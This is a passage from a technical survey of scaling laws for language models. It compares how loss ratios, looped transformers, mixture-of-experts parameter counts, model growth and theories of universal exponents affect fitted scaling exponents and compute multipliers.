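A simpler method fits the ratio of two losses. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, assume that each loss follows a pure power law in compute F. The ratio of a treatment to a baseline is then also a power law:

$$G(F) = \frac{L_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{L_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma\,F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{baseline}} - \beta_{\text{treatment}}.$$

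The coefficient γ is the gap at the start, and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. A negative Δβ means the treatment improves faster. They recommend interpreting Δβ only if a bootstrap test finds its sign significant at the 5 percent level.

They trained 255 transformers, 85 on each of three text collections, with 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and mainly compared test sets instead of architectures. For models trained on one collection, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 3.16 to 1.61, and the loss on science questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes Δβ about −0.05.

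The ratio cancels anything that multiplies both losses by the same factor. When both losses come from one model, that includes random variation between training runs, so the comparison is less noisy than two separate fits. Comparing two architectures takes two runs, so this variation no longer cancels. Effects that both architectures share still do, such as a poor learning-rate rule that hurts both equally. In an appendix, Held and colleagues apply the method to optimisers whose ordinary loss curves were hard to tell apart. The ratio showed Muon well ahead of AdamW at small scale, with the advantage fading as compute grew.

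A shared floor does not cancel in the ratio, because it is added to each loss. As both losses approach the floor, their ratio approaches 1 whatever the exponents are, so the worse architecture appears to be catching up. For P and Q, regressing the logarithm of the loss ratio on log size gives a difference in exponents of 0.030, exactly the difference between the separate fits. But because the two curves bend in nearly the same way, the bend mostly cancels and the residuals become tiny. R-squared rises to 0.9996, and the difference is about 80 standard errors from zero instead of 4. Subtracting the floor first would show that the true difference is zero.

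The gap between humanities and science questions narrows in the same way, with the higher loss falling faster. Because the fitted law has no floor, some of that convergence could be an artefact.

### The choice of loss to fit

All these comparisons fit the loss on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues also measured the loss on reference answers, in bits per byte, averaged over maths, code and general questions. They tried a second hybrid, built on Mamba-2, another recurrent layer. It beat the transformer at most of the seven sizes but lost at the largest, 1 billion parameters, with 0.698 bits per byte against the transformer's 0.682, so the comparison would have favoured the Mamba-2 hybrid without that size.

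The length of the text matters too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a full transformer with six hybrids in which every other layer uses an operation that takes less compute, either a recurrent one or attention restricted to the latest 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The paper fits a power law in parameters and tokens, without a floor, to two losses. The first is the loss on web pages averaging about 500 tokens. The second is the loss on government reports of about 13,000 tokens, counting only tokens whose correct prediction depends on distant text, as determined with a reference model.

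They fitted the laws to models with 15 to 65 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and projected them to 480 million. On the web pages, the curves of all seven architectures nearly coincided. On the long reports, the hybrids differed widely after short training, and the one with the 2,048-token window did worst, but the curves converged with more training.

Qiao and colleagues traced the convergence to the full-attention layers, which all the hybrids share and which do nearly all the long-distance retrieval. Limiting those layers to about 2,048 tokens sharply raised the long-context loss, while the same limit on the more efficient layers barely changed it. They think a wide window slows learning because it covers most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training in retrieving from further back.

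The choice of loss can thus determine whether an architectural difference appears, and in one small test it determined which model was ahead. The team trained a GDN hybrid with 15 million parameters with and without a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. After 100 tokens per parameter, the version with the convolution was ahead on both web pages and the long reports. After 1,000, it still had the lower loss on web pages, 3.929 against 3.942, but it was behind on the long reports, with a perplexity of 11.4 against 11.0.

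## Looped transformers: which parameter count goes on the axis

A scaling exponent depends on the quantity on the horizontal axis as well as on the loss. For an ordinary transformer, parameter count and compute per token are nearly interchangeable, because each parameter outside the embedding table is used once per token. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so its compute per token can increase without adding parameters.

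A looped transformer usually runs a few input layers once, a middle block several times, and a few output layers once. Each repeat of the middle block starts from the previous pass's output and uses the same parameters. Four layers looped four times therefore use as much compute as 16 separate layers but have only four layers of parameters to store. Designers hope the extra computation will help with reasoning without taking up more memory for parameters.

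A looped model usually has a lower loss than an ordinary transformer with the same number of stored parameters, because it does more computation. At equal compute, a looped version of an ordinary transformer usually has the higher loss, because it has fewer parameters. The choice of axis can therefore determine which model looks better. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped models from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tabulates eight earlier studies. Three of them matched stored parameters and let compute grow with the number of passes. None of the eight matched all three of compute, stored parameters and the memory a model needs to keep track of the text it has read.

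### What an extra pass is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* measures how far repeated layers can replace new ones. Its 116 runs cover four loop counts, r = 1, 2, 4 and 8, where r = 1 is an ordinary transformer, and six compute budgets from 4.6 × 10^17 to 2.2 × 10^19 operations. Every model executes 20 layers per token. In the looped models, two input and two output layers run once, and the other 16 come from looping eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. At a given width, all four designs use almost the same compute per token, but the models with r = 2, 4 and 8 store about 61, 41 and 31 percent as many parameters as the ordinary one.

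The study fits all the runs with one law:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

N_once is the number of parameters that run once per token, and N_rec is the number in the loop. The quantity in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of the ordinary transformer that would reach the same loss after the same number of training tokens. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new layers, and 0 if the extra passes added nothing. The fit gives φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

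Suppose each layer has 50 million parameters, and ignore a small extra layer that feeds the input back in before each pass. At r = 4, the model has four layers outside the loop and four inside, so each group has 200 million parameters. Since 4^0.46 = 1.89, the effective count is 200 + 1.89 × 200 = 578 million. The executed count in the table below includes each looped parameter once per pass, so it is proportional to compute per token.

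| Passes | Stored (millions) | Effective (millions) | Executed (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 578 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 300 | 460 | 1,000 |

The model with four passes stores 400 million parameters, performs like an ordinary transformer with 578 million, and uses as much compute per token as one with 1 billion. These ratios are the same at every width, so changing the axis changes only the coefficient of the parameter term. With the fitted α of 0.199, the looped model's coefficient against stored parameters is 7 percent lower than the ordinary transformer's, because (578/400)^(−0.199) = 0.93. Against executed parameters it is 12 percent higher, because (578/1,000)^(−0.199) = 1.12.

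The tokens-per-parameter ratio is ambiguous in the same way. For this model, twenty tokens per parameter means 8 billion tokens if we count stored parameters and 20 billion if we count executed ones. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is 0.16 nats higher at 8 billion tokens than at 20 billion, more than the gap of about 0.1 nats between the best and worst of the four designs.

### Can one value of φ serve all four designs?

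The study lists the residuals of the joint fit by loop count, in nats, with 29 runs for each:

| Passes | Mean residual | Largest residual (absolute) | Typical residual (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.001 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 2 | +0.004 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 4 | −0.006 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 8 | +0.001 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The typical error is about the same for every design, and the mean errors show no trend with the number of passes, which supports a single φ. But the misfit is probably more than noise. When the team repeated the best model of each design at the largest budget, the losses varied by at most 0.003 nats across seeds. In those runs, going from two passes to four raised the loss by 0.022 nats. The mean errors imply that the law overstates this increase by about 0.010 nats on average.

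R-squared is similar for all three choices of φ (0.997 with the fitted value, 0.986 with φ = 0 and 0.955 with φ = 1) because most of the variation in loss comes from the compute budget. But the share of variation left unexplained is five times as large with φ = 0 as with the fitted value, and 16 times as large with φ = 1. Refitting φ on only the smaller budgets gives 0.44, and refitting it on only the larger ones gives 0.49.

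φ also depends on the training recipe. Truncated backpropagation, which saves compute by sending error signals back through only the later passes, lowered the loss but reduced φ to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry parallel streams of information from pass to pass, raised φ to 0.65, though the ordinary transformer in that comparison did not use them.

φ also has different values for benchmark losses. The team refitted the law to the loss on reference answers and found φ = 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The model with 578 million effective parameters on web text would have about 735 million on reading comprehension. Losses on maths word problems were too noisy to fit.

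### Does the gain from looping level off?

A power of r grows without limit, so this law implies that enough passes could replace any number of parameters. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) tested whether this holds in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*. They added passes through a middle block of fixed size, which increased compute but not stored parameters. They compared three rules for the effective parameters that looping adds, where N_loop is the size of the middle block and R is the number of passes.

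| Rule | Effective parameters added | Error at 16 passes | Error at the largest size | Error at the longest training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | (R − 1) N_loop | 0.257 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Power law | (R^φ − 1) N_loop | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Bounded | κ₁ N_loop (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The errors are for runs outside each fit. The linear rule makes the effective count equal to the executed count, and it fails badly. The power-law rule is the iso-depth study's law in different notation. It predicts too much improvement at 16 passes, where the measured loss has flattened, and the bounded rule is more than three times as accurate there. The bounded rule's lead is smaller when predicting a new model size, and that test is weak because the third size was predicted from a fit to only two, 0.3 and 0.6 billion parameters.

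The two studies give different estimates of how much a pass adds. In the final fit by Chen and colleagues, κ₁ is 0.37 and κ₂ is 1.40 for models without experts, so a second pass adds 0.19 of a block and no number of passes can add more than 0.37. With the iso-depth study's φ of 0.46, a second pass adds 0.38 of a block and eight passes add 1.6. Depth may explain part of the gap. The iso-depth study shrinks the loop to keep 20 executed layers, whereas the deepest model in Chen and colleagues' main set of runs executes 228.

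### Active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, with many feed-forward networks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the experts used for one token. Memory depends on the total count and compute on the active count, so the axis of a scaling plot needs to be labeled with the count used, even for models without loops.

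In a looped mixture-of-experts model, the router can pick different experts on each pass, so the passes repeat less of the same computation. Chen and colleagues found that with eight times as many experts as a token uses at once, a token reached 1.7 times as many distinct experts over eight passes as in a single pass. Their law therefore multiplies κ₁ and κ₂ by m^(−0.33), where m is the active share of the parameters. The most that looping can add rises from 0.37 of a block when m = 1 to 0.73 when m = 1/8.

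They also compared two models trained with equal compute. One ran its middle block five times and had 0.3 billion active and 1.3 billion total parameters. The other had no loop, with 0.6 billion active and 2.9 billion total. The looped model solved 41.2 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 42.9 percent for the other model, and scored 31.8 to the other's 29.8 on the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Plotted against total parameters, the looped model looks about twice as efficient on reasoning. But it needed 1.8 times as much compute to produce an answer, and its average over 14 benchmarks was lower, at 46.9 compared with 50.2.

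### When the axis changes the slope

Let M be the executed parameter count, and suppose the excess loss equals aM^(−b). If M is related to the stored count by M = kN^q, then

$$L - E = a\,k^{-b}\,N^{-bq}.$$

When the ratio of M to N is the same at every size, q is 1, so the exponent is the same on both axes and the line only moves up or down, as with the iso-depth models. When the ratio grows with size, q is greater than 1 and the exponent is larger against stored parameters than against executed ones. If the ratio changes in some other way, a straight line on one axis becomes a curve on the other.

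In the models that Chen and colleagues designed, the ratio of executed to stored parameters changes with size because the looped middle block grows from 16 layers to 40 while four layers always run once, and because the embedding table shrinks as a share of the model. With four passes and no extra experts, the ratio rises from about 2 at the smallest size to about 3.3 at the largest, if both counts include the embeddings. Stored parameters grow eightfold over that range and executed parameters about 12-fold, so q is about 1.2. An exponent of 0.10 against executed parameters becomes 0.12 against stored ones. An ordinary transformer with the same exponent against executed parameters would stay at 0.10, so the looped model would seem to scale better only because of the axis.

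Without the embeddings, the ratio rises only from 3.4 to 3.7, and q is about 1.04. Chen and colleagues exclude the embeddings from their fits, which removes most of this distortion. The distortion would grow if designers added passes as they scaled up. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that adding passes this way is best when models train repeatedly on the same text. If only the number of passes grows, the loss falls while the stored count stays fixed, so the exponent against stored parameters has no meaning.

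### Counting the embeddings

Embeddings distort the axis for ordinary transformers too because, as with the LSTMs, the table takes up a larger share of a small model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted the relation between the two counts to Hoffmann and colleagues' models:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where N excludes the embeddings. The table makes up half of the total when N is about 10 million, and less than 5 percent when N is 1 billion. Between 10 million and 160 million, N grows 16-fold and the total only 9.2-fold. An exponent of 0.100 against total parameters is therefore about 0.080 when the researcher leaves out the embeddings.

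Whether embeddings are counted as parameters explains much of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues, who concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who concluded 0.50. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found a power of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same shift with two-layer transformers. Without embeddings, their best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 and their best token count as compute to the power 0.39. These powers should add up to 1, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, but they add up to 1.13, so the estimates are rough.

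The slope of loss against compute also shifts. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057, well below the exponent of about 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Pearce and Song generated losses from that formula at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. They counted only non-embedding compute, fitted a power law without a floor, and got an exponent of 0.066. They recommend that scaling studies count all parameters and include a floor in the fit.

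### Matching every budget at once

Mixture-of-experts models can make the choice of axis unnecessary, because a looped model can nearly match an ordinary one in both compute per token and parameter count. *SMELT* runs the middle half of the layers twice, narrows the layers to offset the compute of the extra pass, and adds experts to restore the parameter count. In one pair of models, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The looped model then used 2.9 percent more compute per token and had 0.4 percent more parameters than the ordinary one.

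Across models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters, excess loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.250 for the looped design and 0.237 for the ordinary one. The study fitted a separate floor to each design, and the looped design's floor was 0.005 nats higher, which slightly steepens its exponent. At 10^21 operations, the looped design reached the same loss with 14.7 percent less compute in the models with the smallest active share, with an interval from 8 to 25 percent. At 10^22 operations, which is beyond the data, the interval widens to 0 to 51 percent.

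Other results at equal compute are less favourable. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Loo-P beyond Language*, adjusted how strongly each pass changes the model's internal signal. In language modelling, this narrowed the gap between the looped model and one with separate layers but did not close it. In 3D reconstruction, their looped model had 34.6 percent fewer parameters than the ordinary one and was more accurate.

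## Model growth: a reported change of exponent, and the argument that exponents are fixed

Running the same layers a fixed number of times saves memory but seldom lowers the loss at equal compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, by a team at New York University and the company Q Labs, tests a related idea, which is to start training with a shallow model and deepen it partway through. The paper reports a steeper exponent than an ordinary transformer's, so the saving in compute grows with scale. Most researchers would expect the exponent to stay the same. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better architectures lowered the loss without making the exponent steeper, and a 2026 position paper argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models.

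### Three stages and a boundary operator

Every model in the study has three stages. A prelude of transformer layers converts the text into a representation e, a core of layers then runs K times, and a coda of layers produces the output. Before each core pass and before the coda, the model applies a boundary operator to its current state h:

$$\mathrm{BO}(h, e) = \mathrm{Norm}(h) + \alpha e.$$

Here α is a weight that the team tunes, not a scaling exponent, and Norm rescales the state to a standard size. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. The total grows with depth, so later layers change it by a smaller fraction and may have almost no effect. Rescaling restores their influence, and adding αe keeps the input available to them.

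Growth means raising K from two to four during training. In the tied version, the model runs the same core more often and gains no parameters. In the untied version, the program copies the trained core and trains the copies separately. A model with two prelude layers, three core layers and three coda layers executes 11 layers per token before the change and 17 after. The change works best between one half and four fifths of the way through training. The team reasons that networks learn simple patterns first, so a model that is deep from the start spends compute on layers it cannot yet use.

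### A separate recipe for each architecture

The team tuned every architecture in the same four steps. First, they searched for the best learning rates, initial weights and other settings at one small size, with a billion training tokens. Second, they tested tokens-per-parameter ratios at five compute budgets. The best ratio was 5 for the ordinary transformer (which they call Vanilla), 6 with the boundary operator and 7 or 8 with growth. Third, they set the timing of the growth. Fourth, they fitted a rule that lowers the learning rate as models get larger.

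With these recipes they trained seven or eight sizes of each architecture on FineWeb, using about 10^18 to 10^20 floating-point operations per run. The Vanilla models had 120 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The team fitted the losses with

$$L(C) = E + A\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma},$$

where C is training compute and C₀ is a fixed reference budget. They estimated the floor E from Vanilla's losses, gave every other architecture the same floor, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each architecture's excess loss.

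### The exponents and the compute multipliers

On FineWeb, the exponent γ is 0.1113 for Vanilla and 0.1168 for Untied-Grow, the untied model with growth. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the exponents are 0.1095 and 0.1146. Each exponent has a standard error below 0.001, so the gap on FineWeb is about four standard errors or more. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because the standard errors treat the floor as known, and the false difference between P and Q in the worked example was also four standard errors from zero.

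A gap of 0.0055 looks negligible, but unequal exponents make the compute multiplier M grow as a power of compute, as they did for the LSTM and the transformer. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, an essay by two members of the team, put it at

$$M(C) \propto C^{\,1 - \gamma_{\mathrm{V}}/\gamma_{\mathrm{G}}} \approx C^{\,0.048},$$

where γ_V is Vanilla's exponent and γ_G is that of the model with growth. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.12.

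The team also measured multipliers by interpolating between neighbouring runs, without fitting a law. The table gives these multipliers relative to Vanilla. The figures for Loop-2 and the first figure for Loop-Grow are calculated from ratios the team reports.

| Model | Difference from Vanilla | Multiplier at 10^18 | Multiplier at 10^20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Vanilla | more layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
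| Operator-1 | boundary operator, one core pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Loop-2 | operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Untied-2 | operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Loop-Grow | operator, two passes growing to four, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Untied-Grow | operator, two passes growing to four, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The extra layers of Deep Vanilla give a constant gain, while the other five gains rise. Untied-Grow stays 1.14 to 1.16 times ahead of Loop-Grow, so sharing weights loses a roughly constant factor. The boundary operator alone, which adds almost no computation, accounts for a good part of the rise.

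For Untied-Grow, the measured multiplier rises by a factor of 1.09 per tenfold increase in compute, a little less than the 1.12 that the fitted exponents imply. The team projects a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, which is 100,000 times the compute of the largest fitted runs. At the measured rate, the multiplier would be about 2.4.

### Does the result survive other floors?

Changing the assumed floor can move a fitted exponent by much more than 0.0055. In the AdamW fits of Ferbach and colleagues, adding a floor moved the exponent by at least 0.022. The multipliers give a better test because the team measured them without assuming a floor. If two architectures had the same true floor and exponent, the multiplier would be constant, as it was for P and Q. Provided that both architectures were equally well tuned, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 rules out a shared floor and exponent, whatever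 the floor's value.

A pure power law fitted over the same budgets would still give Untied-Grow a steeper exponent, but the gap would be smaller, because Untied-Grow has a lower loss and the floor makes up more of it. If the floor is about half of the loss, the gap shrinks from 5 percent to about 3 percent.

If both architectures have Vanilla's exponent and differ only in their floors, matching the multipliers at 10^18 and 10^20 operations requires Untied-Grow's floor to be lower than Vanilla's by 3 percent of Vanilla's excess loss at 10^18. The Vanilla losses reported at three small budgets suggest a floor near 1.7 nats and an excess of about 1.6 nats at 10^18, so the floors would differ by about 0.05 nats. A lower floor is hard to justify, because both architectures read the same text with the same tokeniser and context length. Yet it fits the two multipliers equally well, and it would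 raise the projection at 10^25 from 2.7 to about 4.5. The projection therefore depends on how the floor is treated, although the multiplier rises between 10^18 and 10^20 under every treatment.

### The held-out model and its benchmark loss

As a check, the team trained one Untied-Grow model on FineWeb-Edu with 1.2 × 10^21 operations, eight times the largest compute in the fit. It started with 5 billion parameters and grew to 7.4 billion. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the extrapolated curve.

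In this run, Untied-Grow keeps improving about as fast as the fit predicts, or slightly faster. The run is weaker evidence about the difference between the architectures, because Vanilla was not run at that budget. The quoted multiplier of 1.8 compares two fitted curves that are roughly 0.05 nats apart there, and the prediction for Untied-Grow was off by more than half that gap. The advantage would stand if Vanilla also landed 0.03 nats below its curve, but it would shrink if Vanilla landed lower still.

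The team also measured the benchmark loss on CORE, a set of 22 tasks that includes question answering, reading comprehension and simple algorithms. They averaged the loss per token over each reference answer, then over the examples in a task, then over the tasks. For 17 of the tasks, they fitted a power law with a floor to each architecture's loss, converted the predicted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve shared by both architectures, and combined the results into a forecast of the overall score. The large model's benchmark loss was within 0.002 nats of its forecast, and it scored 0.387 against a forecast of 0.384.

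That score matches the estimated score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about a nineteenth of the compute. The two models were trained on different text, so architecture accounts for only part of the saving. At equal benchmark scores, the fitted curves give a multiplier over Vanilla of 2.5 to 3.5, higher than the multiplier for pretraining loss. Untied-Grow generally has a lower benchmark loss than its pretraining loss would predict, and the gains are clearest on bracket matching and several reading tasks.

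### Why depth might change an exponent

The team explains the result by computational depth, the number of layers that meaningfully affect the prediction. They estimate it by decoding the model's state after every layer as if it were the last, and finding the layer from which the decoded prediction stays close to the final one. At 10^20 operations, the estimate is 20 layers for Deep Vanilla, 24 for Untied-2, which executes as many layers as Deep Vanilla, and 36 for Untied-Grow. The best models get deeper as compute grows, so if the share of layers that contribute little also rises with depth, a method that prevents this should help more at larger scale.

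One experiment supports this account: when the team held the depth at 11 layers and scaled only the width, the operator's advantage stayed constant. Another fits it poorly, because doubling the depth for a given width removed Operator-1's growing advantage, although the deeper models should have benefited most. The depth estimate is also crude, because it does not account for idle layers in the middle of a network.

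The best use of extra passes is different on repeated text. When models read the same 100 million tokens ten times, the best number of tied passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Adding passes took 2.2 times less compute to reach the loss of a larger, carefully regularised model, while separate copies of the core did not beat that model. The extra passes appear to add capacity without adding parameters that can memorise the text.

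### Three mechanisms that would fix the exponents

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by two MIT researchers, takes the opposite view. It holds that a better architecture changes the coefficients of the scaling law and leaves the exponents alone. Its formula for a model of width m (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), depth ℓ and D training tokens is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell},$$

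where L₀ is the floor. Each of the other terms has its own mechanism.

- **Training time.** A language model converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. As the model comes to predict a token with near certainty, the signal that drives further learning fades as a power law, and the loss falls as the training time to the power −1/3. In a single pass over new text, training time is proportional to the number of tokens.
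- **Width.** A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. The resulting interference causes an error proportional to 1/m.
- **Depth.** Successive layers make similar small corrections instead of building a deep hierarchy. Averaging their partly independent errors leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ.

The exponents for parameters and compute follow from these three. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed parameter count N, the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). This ratio is constant, so m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3) and the sum falls as N^(−1/3). Compute C is about 6ND, and the best split keeps D proportional to N, so N and D both grow as C^(1/2) and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). Architecture and data affect only the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ.

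### How well the fixed exponents fit

The evidence comes from refitting published runs with the exponents left free. For four Pythia models, the time exponent was between 0.31 and 0.37. For the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponents were 0.34 ± 0.01 for tokens, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. For the 404 Farseer runs, they were 0.349 ± 0.009 for tokens and 0.30 ± 0.01 for parameters. These are close to the predicted values, though the exponents for width and for Farseer's parameters are two and three standard errors away, respectively.

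The paper first drops runs it considers undertrained, including 80 of the Farseer runs, and chooses the cut-offs that give the smallest standard errors. It also reports an R-squared above 0.995 for the predicted C^(−1/6) law, but this check is partly circular because each point on the curve is the minimum of a fit that assumes exponents of one third.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a further problem in the Farseer runs. If the size term and the data term simply add, the benefit of more tokens cannot depend on the size of the model. In the data it does, because scaling both lowers the loss by more than the separate gains. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

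$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

For models larger than any in the fit, this cut the average error from 1.48 percent of the loss to 0.47 percent. The MIT paper treats such interactions as small corrections. They are small for planning a training run, but an error of 1 percent is about 0.03 nats, which is larger than the difference in loss between a rising multiplier and a constant one.

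All three sets of runs come from ordinary transformers. They support the view that such models have similar exponents, but they don't test the prediction that looped models and mixtures of experts change only the coefficients.

The two positions conflict over the depth term, which is also the least precisely measured. In the formula, this term makes up one sixth of the excess loss of a well-proportioned model, and depth grows as C^(1/6). Suppose wasted layers make Vanilla's depth term fall as ℓ^(−0.8), while Untied-Grow keeps the ideal ℓ^(−1). The two compute exponents would then differ by 1/6 × 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.0056, almost exactly the reported gap. A free fit of the depth exponent gives 0.97 ± 0.20, which does not rule out 0.8. An architecture could therefore change the compute exponent over a wide range of scales without contradicting the published evidence for universality.

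### Language statistics as the source of the data exponent

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) agree that deep architectures share exponents, but they derive the exponents' values from the statistics of the text in three steps.

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−v). A corpus of D tokens has sampling noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can learn from correlations only up to a distance where n^(−v) equals the noise. That distance grows as D^(1/(2v)).
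2. The next token becomes easier to predict as the usable context lengthens, and the remaining unpredictability falls towards its limit as n^(−u).
3. Putting the two together, the excess loss falls as D^(−u/(2v)).

They measured u and v directly. For TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, u is 0.325 and v is 0.88, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured values predict an exponent of 0.141. Small transformers trained on each corpus followed these predicted exponents with no adjustable constant. Different transformer designs and Mamba, a recurrent model, gave consistent values of u, which suggests that u is a property of the text.

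The theory covers training limited by data and assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, and they do not rule out an undiscovered class of architectures with larger exponents. The experiments tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens.

If tokens grow as the square root of compute, a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 would limit the compute exponent to 0.07 to 0.09, whereas a data exponent of one third would allow the MIT paper's one sixth. Vanilla's fitted exponent of 0.111 lies between these values, but the fit is too flexible to distinguish between the two theories. Fixing the exponent at one sixth and raising the floor from 1.7 to about 2.1 nats reproduces Vanilla's fitted curve to within 0.011 nats over the whole range.

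### A case where architecture provably matters

Approximation theory supplies a clear counterexample to any claim that exponents can never depend on architecture. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, compares two versions of the feed-forward layer . A plain layer with the common ReLU activation (which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged) produces a function made of straight pieces. A gated linear unit multiplies such an output by a second linear function, so an active neuron contributes

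$$(Gx + g)(Ux + u) = GU\,x^2 + (Gu + gU)\,x + gu,$$

and the pieces are parabolas.

Suppose a network with n neurons approximates a smooth curve by dividing an interval into n equal pieces. A plain layer joins points on the curve with straight lines, which leaves an error proportional to 1/n². A gated layer fits a parabola in each piece, which leaves an error proportional to 1/n³. Doubling the parameters therefore divides the error by four in a plain layer and by eight in a gated one. Queiruga proves these rates by constructing the weights explicitly, then trains networks with up to 50 neurons and measures exponents in parameter count of 2.18 for plain layers and 3.12 for gated ones.

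The advantage shrinks on harder problems. On a synthetic problem with five inputs the exponents were 0.55 and 1.00, and on measurements of aircraft-wing noise they were 0.25 and 0.39. On California house prices, with eight inputs, both were 0.09. These exponents describe errors in reproducing a function, not log-likelihoods, and Queiruga cautions that the functions a language model learns may not be smooth enough to benefit. The two transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared differed in activation function and in other ways, but their exponents were nearly equal, so any such effect in their language models was small.

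### What each account predicts for benchmark loss

Only the model-growth study measures benchmark loss. The other three accounts are about training text or simple functions, so applying them to reference answers requires an extra assumption.

| Account | What would set the exponent on a benchmark | Compute multiplier between two architectures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model growth | how much of the model's depth is usable | rises with compute |
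| Universality | softmax, overlapping features and averaging over layers | constant |
| Language statistics | how correlations decay in the text being predicted | constant |
| Gated linear units | the smoothness and dimension of the function to be learned | rises where the function is smooth |

Universality seems to apply well to maths and code, since its training-time mechanism needs predictable tokens and reference answers contain many of them. But it also implies similar exponents on every benchmark, and the parameter exponents in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* varied more than threefold between benchmarks. Those estimates are noisy, but the spread is easier to explain if exponents depend on the text.

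Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, offers a way to combine the positions. In a simplified model, a task consists of many components, and the jth most important one contributes j^(−b) to the loss. If a system with N units of capacity has learned the first N^ρ components, and few beyond them, the remaining loss falls as

$$N^{-\rho(b-1)}.$$

The task sets b, and the architecture and training method set ρ. Two architectures share an exponent if and only if they learn components at the same rate. The formula describes an idealised learner. Nobody has yet measured ρ for a language model independently of its loss, so ρ can be chosen to match any exponent.

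### Recipes tuned for one architecture

The model-growth study shows that poor tuning can hide a difference in exponents or create one. When the team trained Operator-1 with Vanilla's settings, its loss at the base size rose by 0.008 nats, and its advantage became constant instead of growing with model size. When they used the same learning rate at every size, the looped and growing models had a larger advantage than with scaled rates. The best learning rate falls fastest for Vanilla, roughly as N^(−0.8), compared with N^(−0.6) for Untied-Grow, so a constant rate hurts large Vanilla models most.

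The whole rise in Untied-Grow's multiplier, from 1.30 to 1.55, corresponds to a change of 2 percent in excess loss, or about 0.02 nats at 10^20 operations. Several kinds of mistuning could reach a fair part of that:

- At 330 million parameters, a learning rate wrong by a factor of two costs Vanilla about 0.015 nats. The fitted rule is probably much closer than that. An error of two standard errors in its exponent would put the rate off by about 30 percent at the largest size, which costs about 0.002 nats.
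- Vanilla uses 5 tokens per parameter at every size. A test for drift in the best ratio gave p = 0.087, which does not establish a drift but does not exclude one. If the best ratio doubled by the top of the range, the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues imply a cost of about 0.006 nats.
- The two growth models use a timing fitted separately for each size, which Vanilla has no counterpart for. A fixed timing changed the loss by less than 0.002 nats.

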